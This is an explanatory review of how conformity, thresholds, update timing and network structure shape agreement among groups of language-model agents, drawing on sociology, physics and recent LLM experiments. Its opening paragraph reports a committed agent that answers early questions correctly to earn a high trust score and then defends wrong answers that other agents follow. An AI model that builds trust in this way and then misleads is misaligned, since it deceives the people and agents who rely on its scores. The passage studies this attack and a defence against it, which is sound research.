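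The scores did harm when the committed agent answered the ten opening questions correctly and only then began defending wrong answers. It kept its high score, and the other agents had instructions to follow it. Between 46% and 95% of answers turned wrong, far more than with no defence. When the owner kept updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions, the range fell to 8–36%. That was better than no defence for two of the five models and worse for the other three.

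The defence also depends on questions with known answers. It would not work for a choice between two equally good file formats, because an agent that always writes A is never wrong.

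## What changes when agents have different thresholds?

Agents with different thresholds usually abandon a consensus under weaker outside influence than identical agents would. Those with the lowest thresholds switch first, and each switch brings others closer to their own thresholds. But if too few agents have intermediate thresholds, the switching stops partway and the group stays divided.

Copies of one model with the same prompt and memory have the same threshold. Thresholds vary when a project mixes models, or when copies of one model have different roles, instructions or memories.

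### A hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gave sociology its standard example. A hundred people in a square might start a riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join a single rioter, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred riot.

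If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with somebody whose threshold is 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by only one person. For the same reason, fifty agents may all write format A without all leaning towards it.

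A random crowd rarely forms such a perfect chain. Granovetter considers crowds of a hundred that form at random in a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0%. In another 14%, exactly one person has a threshold of 0%, but nobody has a threshold of 1%. So about half of the crowds end with at most one rioter.

*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) solves a similar case in which one person always starts a riot and the others have random thresholds for joining, between 1 and N, the size of the group. Everyone joins with probability 1/N, and the average share that joins is about √(π/(2N)). In a group of 100, the chance that everyone joins is 1%, and the average share that joins is about 12%.

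### From thresholds to an outcome

Let F(x) be the share of agents with thresholds at or below x. If a share x uses A now and everyone then revises, the new share is F(x). The group is in a steady state when

x = F(x).

As with the tanh curve for identical agents, the steady states are the points where a rising curve, here F(x) plotted against x, crosses the diagonal. The share on A grows where the curve lies above the diagonal and shrinks where it lies below. A steady state is therefore stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above, as *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) explains. A group that starts with nobody on A stops at the first such crossing. Many low thresholds are not enough for a large cascade, as *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) stresses, because the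 curve must stay above the diagonal until the share on A is large.

A constant push of e lowers every agent's threshold by e/2, just as the mild instruction with e = 0.2 lowered the threshold from 50% to 40%. This shifts the whole curve left by e/2. As before, the agreement on B breaks when the lowest crossing meets the middle one.

The next table applies this to a very large group whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 50%. Every agent sees all the others and best-responds without errors.

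| Standard deviation of thresholds | Push that breaks the agreement on B | On A just before the jump | On A just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical agents) | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 points | 0.75 | 2% | 100% |
| 10 points | 0.57 | 5% | 100% |
| 20 points | 0.29 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 30 points | 0.10 | 23% | 95% |
| 40 points or more | no jump | – | – |

The average threshold is 50% in every row, but the critical push falls from 1.00 to 0.10. Part of the effect in the lower rows comes from committed agents. At a standard deviation of 30 points, about 5% of agents have thresholds below 0% and always use A, while another 5% have thresholds above 100% and never use it.

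Granovetter found a similar jump without any outside influence. In his model of a riot, he gave a hundred people an average threshold of 25 and varied only the spread. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly all do when it is just above. As the spread grows further, the number falls back towards fifty, because more people have thresholds too high ever to be met.

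Varied thresholds can look like weak conformity. Suppose thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal one, centered on 50% with a standard deviation of about 45/β percentage points. F is then exactly the tanh curve of a group of identical agents with conformity strength β, so someone who records only the share on A cannot tell the two groups apart. However, the minority keeps changing among the identical agents, because their choices are random, while in the varied group it always consists of the same agents.

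The lowest and highest thresholds matter more than those in the middle. Fontanari studies very large groups in which one agent starts and the share of agents with thresholds at or below x is F(x) = x^α. When α is 0.9, which gives slightly more low thresholds than an even spread, everyone eventually joins. When α is 1.1, almost nobody does. In a variant with many very high thresholds, only about one agent in a thousand joins when α is 0.9.

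### One large jump or many small ones

Physicists use the same mathematics to describe magnets, in the *random-field Ising model*. A magnet consists of many small domains, each of which points up or down. Each domain responds to an outside magnetic field, its neighbours and a fixed local field that varies randomly from domain to domain. In the terms used here, the outside field is the push e and the local field is a bias h that varies from agent to agent. The model has no random errors.

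In *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues simulated this model while slowly raising the outside field. When the local fields vary little, an early flip sets off an avalanche of flips through most of the magnet. When they vary a lot, each domain flips roughly when the outside field cancels its own local field, and the avalanches stay small. Near a critical amount of variation, avalanches of all sizes occur.

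Suppose that each agent that switches to A makes another n agents switch directly, on average. In a large group where everyone sees everyone, n is the slope of F. The formula that Sethna and colleagues derive for the sizes of avalanches implies an average size of

1 / (1 − n).

This is two agents if n is 0.5 and ten if n is 0.9. Once n reaches 1, a single switch can cause a large part of the group to switch. Wider variation in thresholds lowers n because fewer agents are close to switching at any moment.

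When every agent sees all the others, the jump disappears once the standard deviation of the biases reaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the 40-percentage-point limit in the table. *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis* (Sethna, Dahmen and Perković) gives a critical value of 2.16 times the pull of one neighbour for a three-dimensional grid where each domain has six neighbours. That corresponds to a standard deviation of only 18 percentage points in the thresholds, so less variety is needed to break up the jump when each agent sees few others.

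A group's history can still matter when its response is smooth. *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* compares networks where everyone sees everyone, in which hysteresis disappears together with the jump, with tree-like networks, in which hysteresis remains even when thresholds vary widely. An operator could therefore see the share on A rise gradually as the push increases, but not fall back along the same path as the push decreases.

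The model also has a kind of memory. If the push rises to some level, falls partway and then returns to that level, every agent returns to the choice it had when the push first reached it. Sethna and colleagues prove this by comparing two groups. If the first group has an agent on A wherever the second does, and its push is never weaker, this stays true, because each of its agents sees at least as much support for A. So only a push stronger than the earlier one wins new agents. The proof requires the push to change slowly and agents to make no errors, so the result would hold only roughly for language models.

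### Can the group stay split?

Suppose half of the fifty file-format agents have a threshold of 20% and the other half have a threshold of 80%, so the average is again 50%. Without any push, the group can stay all on B, all on A, or split, with the low-threshold half on A and the high-threshold half on B. If all the agents start on B, a push slightly above 0.4 moves the low-threshold half to A, and the rest follow only when the push reaches about 0.6.

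*Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* (2016) finds the same pattern in networks that mix types of agents, where the curve can cross the diagonal five times instead of three. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* finds that best-responding agents in sparse random networks with normally distributed thresholds can get trapped in partial agreement, and that the number of such traps grows exponentially with the number of agents.

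Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, prove when a lasting split is impossible. Their agents best-respond and revise one at a time, at random moments. Agent i gives each neighbour a weight, and w_i is the total. The push on it, e_i, has the same units as the weights, so e_i/w_i corresponds to the push e of the earlier sections. Agent i's threshold for choosing A is

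1/2 − e_i / (2w_i).

The push can differ between agents and change over time, as long as each agent's push stays between a lowest value l_i and a highest value u_i.

Now divide the agents into a camp on A and a camp on B, neither of them empty. For agent i, let a_i be the weight of its neighbours on A and b_i the weight of those on B. The split can sustain itself if the push can keep every agent where it is:

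a_i + u_i ≥ b_i for every agent on A, and
b_i − l_i ≥ a_i for every agent on B.

If no split meets all of these inequalities, the group is certain to reach consensus at some point, from any starting state and under any push within the range. If some split meets them, some constant push within the range makes that split permanent.

Whether the group then keeps its consensus depends on how far the push can go. An agent is stuck on A while e_i is above w_i, because even unanimous neighbours on B cannot outweigh the push. It is stuck on B while e_i is below −w_i. Assuming that no split can sustain itself, Arditti and colleagues prove the following:

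- If the push can never make any agent stuck, the group settles permanently on A or on B. The outcome depends on the start, the push and the order in which agents revise.
- If even the lowest push leaves some agent stuck on A, and no agent can ever be stuck on B, the whole group settles on A. The same holds with A and B exchanged.
- If the push can make an agent stuck on A at one time and make the same or another agent stuck on B at another time, a suitable sequence of pushes can flip the group back and forth for ever.

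### Seven agents, one of them pushed

Arditti and colleagues illustrate this with seven agents, of which only agent 1 receives a push. Agent 1's neighbours have a total weight of 3. Agent 2 watches only agent 1. Agents 3 to 7 each also have neighbours with a total weight of 3, at least 2 of which comes from lower-numbered agents.

No split can last in this network. If any agents disagree with agent 1, the lowest-numbered of them sees mostly agents with lower numbers, which all agree with agent 1. The disagreeing agent therefore switches at its next revision. This holds no matter how strong the push on agent 1 is.

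While the push stays between −3 and 3, agent 1 can never be stuck, and the group locks into one consensus or the other. In one set of simulations, the push varied between −2 and 1, and groups that started differently settled on different options. When the push is always above 3, agent 1 moves to A and stays there, and the other six follow it, whatever the group's starting state. When the push can go past both limits, for instance by varying between −3.1 and 3.1, it can keep switching the whole group between the two consensuses indefinitely.

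A single pushed agent has this power only because the others give it enough weight, directly or through one another. In the file-format example, each of the fifty agents weighs the other forty-nine equally. A push above 49 on one agent would keep it on A whatever the others did. But each of the others would see one user of A and forty-eight users of B, so they would stay on B and the pushed agent would be the only one using A.

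The preliminary paper *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) shows that any mix of thresholds on a network is equivalent to a single common threshold on a network with different weights, meaning how much each agent counts the others. For example, an agent that needs to see ten users of A behaves exactly like one that needs a total weight of 1 but counts each user as one tenth. An operator who can't change a model's threshold may therefore get the same result by changing how much of the other agents' work the model sees.

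The theorem is exact for agents that have sharp thresholds and make no errors. Language models respond along a smoother curve, so limits such as ±3 would be less sharp. Checking every split is also laborious, since seven agents allow 126 splits and fifty allow about 10^15.

### Mixed groups of language models

The same smoothing should occur when models with different leanings work together. The group's response is then the average of the models' curves:

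next m = average over all agents of tanh[β_i(m + h_i + e)],

where β_i and h_i are the conformity strength and bias of agent i. If steep curves have their midpoints in different places, their average is less steep.

Suppose that all agents have β = 3, and that half lean towards A by 0.5 and half lean towards B by 0.5, so the leanings cancel on average. If a large group of these agents agrees on B, a push of about 0.08 towards A moves it to A, compared with 0.43 for identical agents with no leaning. The A-leaning agents alone could not stay in agreement on B, because their leaning of 0.5 is above the critical value of 0.43. Adding the B-leaning agents makes lock-in on B possible, though a weak push can break it.

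Okawa compared uniform and mixed groups of three agents at a temperature of 1.2, varying the added score that favours one answer. Each uniform group had three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek, and each mixed group had one agent of each. Across the range of added scores, the final collective opinion went from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Okawa predicted the mixed results from curves fitted only to the uniform groups, and the predictions came close.

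This supports the averaging formula, but it is weak evidence that variety prevents lock-in. The range for the uniform groups comes from three models with different leanings, so a mixed group would fall within it even if its agents ignored one another. Each result comes from only twenty runs of three agents, so an average could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2. And as in Okawa's other experiments, no group started with an agreement to break.

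Okawa also tested groups that mixed sampling temperatures instead of models. For the investment task, two agents had a temperature of 1.4, two had 1.5 and two had 1.6. For a task in which agents judged which of two chatbot answers was better, the temperatures were 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, with two agents at each. Every agent in the comparison groups had a temperature of 1.5. The figures after ± are standard errors.

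| Measure | Same temperature | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Share invested in US companies | 91.8% ± 1.0 | 89.8% ± 1.0 |
| Judges' bias towards their own model's answers | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judges' agreement with human ratings | 86.9% ± 1.0 | 87.8% ± 1.5 |

All three differences go in the direction Okawa predicted, but each is small enough that it could be due to chance. The investment results are averages over 50 runs, and the judging results are averages over 148 pairs of answers. Group size may also have affected the results, since the mixed groups had six investors and ten judges, while Okawa's original groups had ten investors and six judges. A real test would need models with clearly different thresholds, a group that already agrees, and a push that increases until the agreement breaks.

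### First movers need followers

Differences in thresholds weaken an agreement on B only if some agents switch before anyone else has and enough others follow at each step. With a push e, the agents with thresholds below e/2 switch first. After k of N agents have switched, the process stops unless at least one remaining agent has a threshold at or below k/(N − 1) + e/2.

Take the fifty agents on B and the mild instruction with e = 0.2, which lowers each threshold by ten points. The agents now have these thresholds:

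| Agents | Threshold before the push | Threshold with the push | Share on A they see when their turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | below 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| 25 | 50% | 40% | 51% |

The agents in every row switch, so the whole group moves to A. The average threshold before the push is about 38%. If all fifty agents had that threshold, the same instruction would lower it to 28% and nobody would move.

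If the thresholds in the third row rise from 40% to 50%, the process stops with fifteen agents on A, because the other thirty-five see a share of 31% and need 40%. The average threshold has risen by only two points, but the group has lost its agreement on B without reaching one on A. Deleting the instruction doesn't restore agreement, because each of the fifteen sees fourteen others on A, or 29%, which is above its own threshold of 8% or 20%. The project therefore keeps two file formats.

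An operator who wants to move a group therefore needs to know the thresholds of the most easily moved agents and where the gaps between thresholds are. The average threshold is little help in finding either. If B is a format the whole project depends on, the same five agents are a weakness, because a mild push in the wrong direction moves them first.

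## Does it matter when agents update?

Suppose two agents start with different file formats, A and B, and each updates by copying the other's format. If they update at the same time, they swap formats at every step and never agree. If they take turns, the first to update adopts the other's format, and they agree after one step.

The fifty file-format agents can get stuck in the same way. Without an instruction, their threshold is 50%. If they are evenly split, each agent sees twenty-four others using its own format and twenty-five using the alternative. When the agents update in rounds, all fifty therefore switch every time. When they update one at a time, the first agent to switch makes the split 26 to 24, and the rest follow the larger side.

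Timing can also decide which format the group settles on. With the mild instruction and a threshold of 40%, suppose twenty of the fifty agents use A. If they revise together in rounds, everyone switches in the first round, leaving thirty agents on A, and all fifty choose A in the next. If they revise one at a time in random order, the group settles on A with 60% probability and on B with 40%, depending on who moves first.

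### Agents that revise in rounds

Adam and colleagues prove that when influence is mutual, best-responding agents that revise in rounds end up either in a fixed state or in a cycle of two states. Each agent then keeps one choice for good or switches in every round. The theorem holds for any undirected network (one where every agent sees exactly those agents that see it), any mix of thresholds and any starting state. Goles and Olivos had already proved similar bounds for cellular automata, networks of simple units that update by a fixed rule.

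The proof converts simultaneous updates into sequential ones by replacing each agent with two copies, one odd and one even. It links each odd copy only to the even copies of that agent's neighbours. Odd copies revise in odd rounds and even copies in even rounds. No two odd copies are linked, so it makes no difference whether they revise together or one after another. Adam and colleagues also add agents that never change, arranged so that every ordinary agent follows the majority of an odd number of neighbours.

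A *conflict link* joins two agents that use different options. An agent switches only when most of its neighbours use the other option, so every switch reduces the number of conflict links. That number can't fall below zero, so the copies eventually stop switching. From then on, each original agent makes the same choice in every second round.

A group of n agents has at most on the order of n² links, so it reaches its final state or cycle within a constant times n² rounds. On trees, and on rings with an even number of agents, n rounds are enough. The general bound is very loose. For fifty agents that all see one another, it is 17,450 rounds, but if those agents have identical thresholds, they need at most two.

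The theorem still holds if some links count for more than others, or even if some links push agents to differ, as long as each link has the same weight in both directions. One-way influence allows longer cycles. For example, if three agents are arranged in a ring and each copies the one before it, a single A moves round the ring and returns to its starting point every three rounds.

Some networks are especially prone to swapping. Suppose the fifty agents are split into twenty-five writers and twenty-five reviewers, and each agent reads only the other team's files. If the writers start on A and the reviewers on B, the two teams swap formats in every round. Adam and colleagues show that on any network that divides this way, each pair of fixed states produces one two-step cycle, so a network with F fixed states has F(F − 1)/2 of these cycles. A square grid also divides this way, because if it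 is coloured like a chessboard, agents on white squares have neighbours only on black squares, and vice versa.

The mild instruction has no effect on this swapping, because each team sees either 0% or 100% of the other team on A, and only an outside push above 1 would bring the threshold below 0%. The swapping is also easy to miss, because the collective opinion m is zero in every round and an operator who looks only at every second round sees a stable split.

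### Agents that revise one at a time

Single revisions settle because each switch raises a quantity that cannot rise for ever. Score every pair of linked agents +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Then, for each agent i with d_i neighbours and threshold q_i, add (1 − 2q_i)d_i if it uses A, or subtract it if it uses B. Call the total Φ. If a_i of the agent's neighbours use A and it switches from B to A, Φ changes by

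4(a_i − q_i d_i).

This is positive exactly when A is the agent's best response. A switch to B changes Φ by the same amount with the opposite sign. Φ therefore rises every time an agent switches to its best response, and because a finite group has only finitely many states, the switching must stop.

In the example that began with five agents on A and forty-five on B, Φ starts at 383 and rises to 735 when all fifty use B. Φ would be 1,715 if all fifty used A, but to get there it would first have to fall to −73, when twenty agents use A. Single best responses never lower Φ, so no sequence of them can move the group from its starting point to all A.

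When agents update at the same time, each one assumes that the others won't change. Each of the two opposed agents at the start of this section expects to raise Φ from −1 to +1 by switching. But both switch, so they still disagree and Φ stays at −1.

The argument again requires mutual influence. In the ring of three agents, agent 1 copies agent 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. Suppose agent 1 starts on A and the others start on B. If they revise in the fixed order 2, 1, 3, they return to the starting state after every six revisions and never agree, even though only one agent revises at a time.

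Updating in a random order avoids this problem when every agent wants to match its neighbours. From any state, the agents picked at random may happen to be only those that want to move to A, until none is left, and then only those that want to move to B, until none is left. Each move to B reduces the support for A, so there is still no agent that wants to move to A, and the group is at an equilibrium. This sequence needs at most two revisions per agent. However unlikely it is, it will happen eventually if the agents keep revising at random.

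Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) prove in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* that agents who all want to match their neighbours almost surely reach an equilibrium, whatever the network and the mix of thresholds. This holds whether agents revise one at a time or sometimes together. It also holds if every agent wants to avoid a common choice, like drivers avoiding a busy road. Cycles must therefore have some other cause, such as agents that imitate others instead of best-responding, or a mixture of agents that want to match and agents that want to differ. For example, if one agent wants to match its only neighbour and the neighbour wants to differ, one of them will always want to switch.

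Agents can reach an equilibrium in which they disagree or all hold the wrong opinion. In *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks*, Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) study individuals whose private opinions lean towards the truth and who asynchronously revise their stated opinions to match the majority of their neighbours. On some networks the group is unlikely to reach consensus, and on some it can settle on the wrong opinion.

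### Skipped rounds and old information

In real systems, some agents often update at the same time while others wait. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) let each agent revise independently with some probability in each round. They bound the time to equilibrium using this probability, each agent's number of neighbours, and a quantity like Φ.

Each agent revises with probability p in a given round. Two opposed agents agree as soon as exactly one of them revises, which takes 1 / [2p(1 − p)] rounds on average, or two rounds at p = 0.5, about six at 0.9 and about fifty at 0.99. A larger group can reach agreement faster. At p = 0.99, the fifty evenly split agents need only about three rounds, because any small imbalance in who skips a round gives one format a majority that everyone sees.

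The writers and reviewers hardly benefit from skipped rounds. Even at p = 0.9, the swapping can stop only after at least thirteen members of one team skip the same round, which has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any round. Ramazi and colleagues' guarantee still applies, but the swapping may continue for longer than any project lasts.

The guarantee also depends on chance. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) proves that if a game has two or more equilibria and best responses are always unique, some schedule of revisions can keep the agents changing forever. Such a schedule may let several agents revise at once, as with the two agents that always revise together. The result also covers agents that remember a limited number of past rounds, so a short memory doesn't rule out endless switching.

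Agents that revise at different times can still act in rounds if their information is old. Suppose the fifty agents each revise once an hour, at different times, but the software updates the list of formats only on the hour. All fifty then respond to the same list, as if they had revised together. An operator who wants to prevent swapping should therefore check when agents receive new information as well as when they act on it. Even two agents that take turns can repeat the same six revisions indefinitely if each sees the other's choice as it was one revision earlier.

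Agents may also see only some of their neighbours when they revise. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) proves that, when agents revise one at a time, the group either reaches an equilibrium, if one exists, or keeps changing state, with a fixed long-run share of time in each state. The proof uses a chance sequence in which each agent sees only the neighbour closest to a committed agent, so the committed agent's choice spreads from one agent to the next. Agents can adopt that choice this way even if they would have resisted it after seeing all their neighbours.

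### Fast and slow agents

If agents revise at random moments but some revise more often than others, the possible end states remain the same, because an agent that already has its best response keeps it however often it reconsiders. But unequal rates can change which end state the group reaches.

In the example with twenty agents on A and a threshold of 40%, the group abandons whichever format the next agent to revise is using. If the users of A revise three times as often as the users of B, the chance that the group ends on B rises from 40% to 67%. Slow agents keep displaying their choice while fast ones adjust to it. A slow model could therefore have more influence in a project that mixes models.

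The same holds for agents with a smooth response curve. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, write a version of the rule in which each agent revises during a round with probability ε. For a group where everyone sees everyone, it becomes

new m = (1 − ε)m + ε tanh[β(m + h + e)].

In a steady state, m equals the tanh term and ε drops out, so the critical push is the same whether all agents revise in each round or only a few do. The group does move more slowly when ε is small. Okawa likewise treats the effect of sequential updating as random noise whose variance is of order 1/N for N agents, so the effect is negligible in large groups.

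Timing matters more if agents avoid the majority, which would make β negative. At β = −2, with no bias or push, a large group swings between m = 0.96 and m = −0.96 if all agents revise in each round. If fewer than two thirds revise in each round, the group settles at an even split. Okawa's fits for GPT models on the task with Jane and John suggested avoidance, so real groups could swing this way if the avoidance were strong enough.

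### Timing when agents make errors

Rare errors make the difference between rounds and turns much larger. Suppose the two copying agents make the wrong choice in 1% of revisions. If they revise in turn, an error makes them disagree, but the next revision nearly always restores agreement, so they disagree about 1% of the time. If they revise together, only an error can start or end a disagreement, so they disagree half the time.

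Errors can also change which equilibrium a group ends up in most often over the long run. In the *logit response*, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the payoff the agent loses by making it. Suppose one agent revises at a time, and a quantity like Φ always changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. If errors are rare, the group then spends most of its time, in the long run, in the state where that quantity is highest. In the file-format game with the mild instruction, that state is consensus on A, although the group could take extremely long to reach it.

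This result depends on the revision rule. Suppose three agents always receive the same payoff, which depends on their choices as follows:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 10 |
| B | B | A | 9 |
| B | A | A | 8 |
| A | B | B | 6 |
| any other combination | | | 0 |

The combinations worth 10, 9 and 6 are equilibria. If the agents revise one at a time and errors are rare, they spend most of their time at AAA, the best equilibrium. To get from there to ABB, they must pass through a combination worth 0, which requires an error that lowers the value by 10. Getting back requires an error that lowers it by only 6.

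Agents may instead sometimes revise at the same time. Suppose the group is at AAA and agent 1 chooses B by mistake, an error of size 2. Agent 1's best response is now to return to A, while agent 2's is to switch to B. If both move at once, the group lands on ABA, which is worth 0. Agent 3 may then revise next, and its best response is B, which leads to ABB. The group can therefore get from AAA to ABB after an error of size 2, but leaving ABB still takes an error of size 6. As errors become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time at ABB, the worst of the three equilibria.

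Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterise the long-run states for any revision rule and examine how far the choice between equilibria depends on that rule. The plain file-format game is less sensitive to update timing than the three-agent example because every agent wants to match the others, so a move towards A never makes B more attractive to anyone else. As long as agents can also revise one at a time, occasional joint revisions don't change which consensus prevails in the long run when errors are rare.

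### What is known about language models

Debates between language models often run in rounds, where all the agents read the previous answers and then reply at the same time. The models could therefore swap positions for the reasons above. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had one randomly chosen agent revise at a time, partly to avoid these oscillations and partly because connected agents usually have no common clock.

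Their prompts also reminded each agent of its last answer, and models differed in how readily they abandoned it. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. That threshold would keep fifty evenly split agents from swapping answers, since each sees only 51% disagreement, but the writers and reviewers could still swap because each sees 100%.

GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority disagreed. If 40% disagreement were enough to make an agent switch, a group of fifty split 30 to 20 would swap sides in every round if all the agents updated at once. If they updated one at a time, the split would fluctuate until the minority happened to fall below 40%, and then the group would reach agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not run their groups in rounds, so they did not test this difference.

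El and colleagues ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents, using four small models. Each group responded to either mathematics questions or political statements over eight rounds of messages. In most settings, agents that never changed sides were the most common, followed by "oscillators", which changed sides more than twice. Agents that changed once or twice were comparatively rare.

This looks like the theorem of Adam and colleagues, in which agents either stay put or keep switching. El and colleagues also note that revising in rounds can create oscillations. But the oscillators may simply have been undecided. An agent that answered at random in every round would count as an oscillator 86% of the time. The researchers also selected questions on which the models' repeated answers varied most, because the groups would hardly have changed their answers otherwise.

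They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini agents that revised one at a time, at random moments. An agent saw the latest message from each neighbour, including any that had arrived since the last full step. It revised about four times during a run, compared with eight in the version with rounds. El and colleagues describe the results as similar, but they report only how well various models predicted the agents' answers, on networks left out of the fitting among others:

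| Questions | Timing | Correct if every agent keeps its first answer | Correct with El and colleagues' best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political statements | in rounds | 71.6% | 80.3% |
| Political statements | one at a time | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Mathematics | in rounds | 57.7% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics | one at a time | 65.0% | 65.9% |

Agents that revised one at a time stayed closer to their first answers. Timing could explain this, but these agents also had half as many chances to change. The fitted model had a clear advantage when agents updated in rounds but very little when they updated one at a time, so the success of such models in synchronous groups may not carry over to systems without a common clock. El and colleagues do not report how many asynchronous groups agreed or how many agents in them oscillated, which are the figures needed to check the theory's main prediction.

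Other recent work adds little about timing. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models debated the attributes of products, such as the shape of a pendant. They often agreed after one or two rounds, but in some debates one or both agents kept changing their answers and never settled. These agents could have been swapping answers, or they could have been unsure. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measured how many rounds pairs of models needed to agree on dilemmas in synchronous debates, and how often they changed their verdicts. Neither measure shows whether an established agreement would survive a change in timing.

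The experiments in earlier sections cannot show whether it matters when agents update. De Marzo and colleagues had agents revise one at a time, and Okawa had them revise simultaneously, but the two studies also used different models, prompts and tasks. A fair test would give the same agents the same number of revisions under both rules, start some groups evenly split and others in agreement, and count how many groups agree, stay divided or keep switching.

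## Does it matter who talks to whom?

Who reads whom affects how fast a group of language models agrees and which agents change their answers. In most experiments so far, it has had much less effect on what the group agrees on, which depends mainly on the model and the topic. The main exception is a network that keeps agents with different opinions apart, because such a group may never agree.

### What averaging predicts

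The standard theory of averaging comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it reads:

new opinion of agent i = Σ_j w_ij × (opinion of agent j).

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The group always converges on a shared opinion if every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

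Suppose three agents estimate the probability that format A is better. Agent 1 reads agents 2 and 3, but those two read only agent 1. Each agent gives half the weight to its own last estimate and splits the rest equally among the agents it reads.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.625 |

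The agents converge on 0.60, although their opinions averaged 0.50 at the start. Agent 1 has twice the influence of either of the others because both of them read it. In general, the final opinion is Σ π_i × (starting opinion of agent i), where the influences π_i add up to 1 and satisfy

π_j = Σ_i π_i w_ij.

An agent is therefore influential if influential agents give it weight. In the example, the influences are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If agents 1 and 2 swapped starting opinions, the group would settle on 0.40.

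The network also determines the speed. The gap between agents 2 and 3 halves in every round. In general, disagreement eventually shrinks by a factor of |λ₂| per round, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging scales a particular pattern of opinions.) The time it takes disagreement to halve is then

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds.

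If all three agents read one another, λ₂ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. All three then have equal influence, so they settle on 0.50 no matter which agent starts with which opinion. Who reads whom affects the speed of agreement much more in larger groups. If twenty agents each give 60% of the weight to their own opinion, disagreement halves about every 1.3 rounds when everyone reads everyone, but only about every 35 rounds when they form a ring and each reads only the two agents beside it.

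An agent's influence also determines how much a push on that agent alone moves the group. An instruction that raises agent 1's opinion by 0.01 per round eventually raises the whole group's by 0.005 per round, compared with 0.0025 if agent 2 receives it. If all three receive it, the group's opinion rises by 0.01 per round in any network, so when agents purely average, changing who talks to whom can't protect them against a push that reaches everyone.

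### The right speed and the wrong destination

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested both predictions on groups of twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. Most groups had random networks, while a few formed a ring or let every agent read all the others. Each agent started in favour of, neutral on or against a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, then exchanged written statements with its neighbours for 80 rounds. The prompt told each agent how much to rely on its own last opinion, usually 60% or 80%. A separate model scored the statements, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

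The formula predicted the speed of convergence well. In fifty discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 along a nearly exponential curve. Across 110 experiments with different networks and self-weights, the average time for disagreement to halve was close to the predicted time.

The prediction of agents' final opinions did no better than chance, putting them in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The topic mattered more. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay there. On veganism, groups drifted in favour instead.

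The formula's success in predicting speed partly reflects how well Gemini follows instructions. An agent that relies heavily on its own last opinion changes slowly, and the prompts gave each agent a percentage for how much to rely on it. When Yazici and colleagues removed these percentages, the average final spread of opinions rose from 0.083 to 0.165. They compared halving times with the formula only for groups whose prompts included the percentages.

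### Models that do not average

Dhayalkar tested the averaging rule one exchange at a time, on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model saw a chat in which it had already given a probability that a claim was true and another participant had replied with a different or equal number, and it then gave a new probability. The 45 claims included facts, popular myths and open questions. Dhayalkar combined seven starting opinions with seven peer opinions and four wordings of the peer's message, plus a control in which the model simply reconsidered, for a total of 73,080 measurements. To avoid random variation, Dhayalkar calculated each new opinion from the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible number.

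If the models averaged, every figure in this table would be zero:

| Model | New opinion outside the range of the two it saw | Moved away from the peer | Average drift on facts | Average drift on myths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
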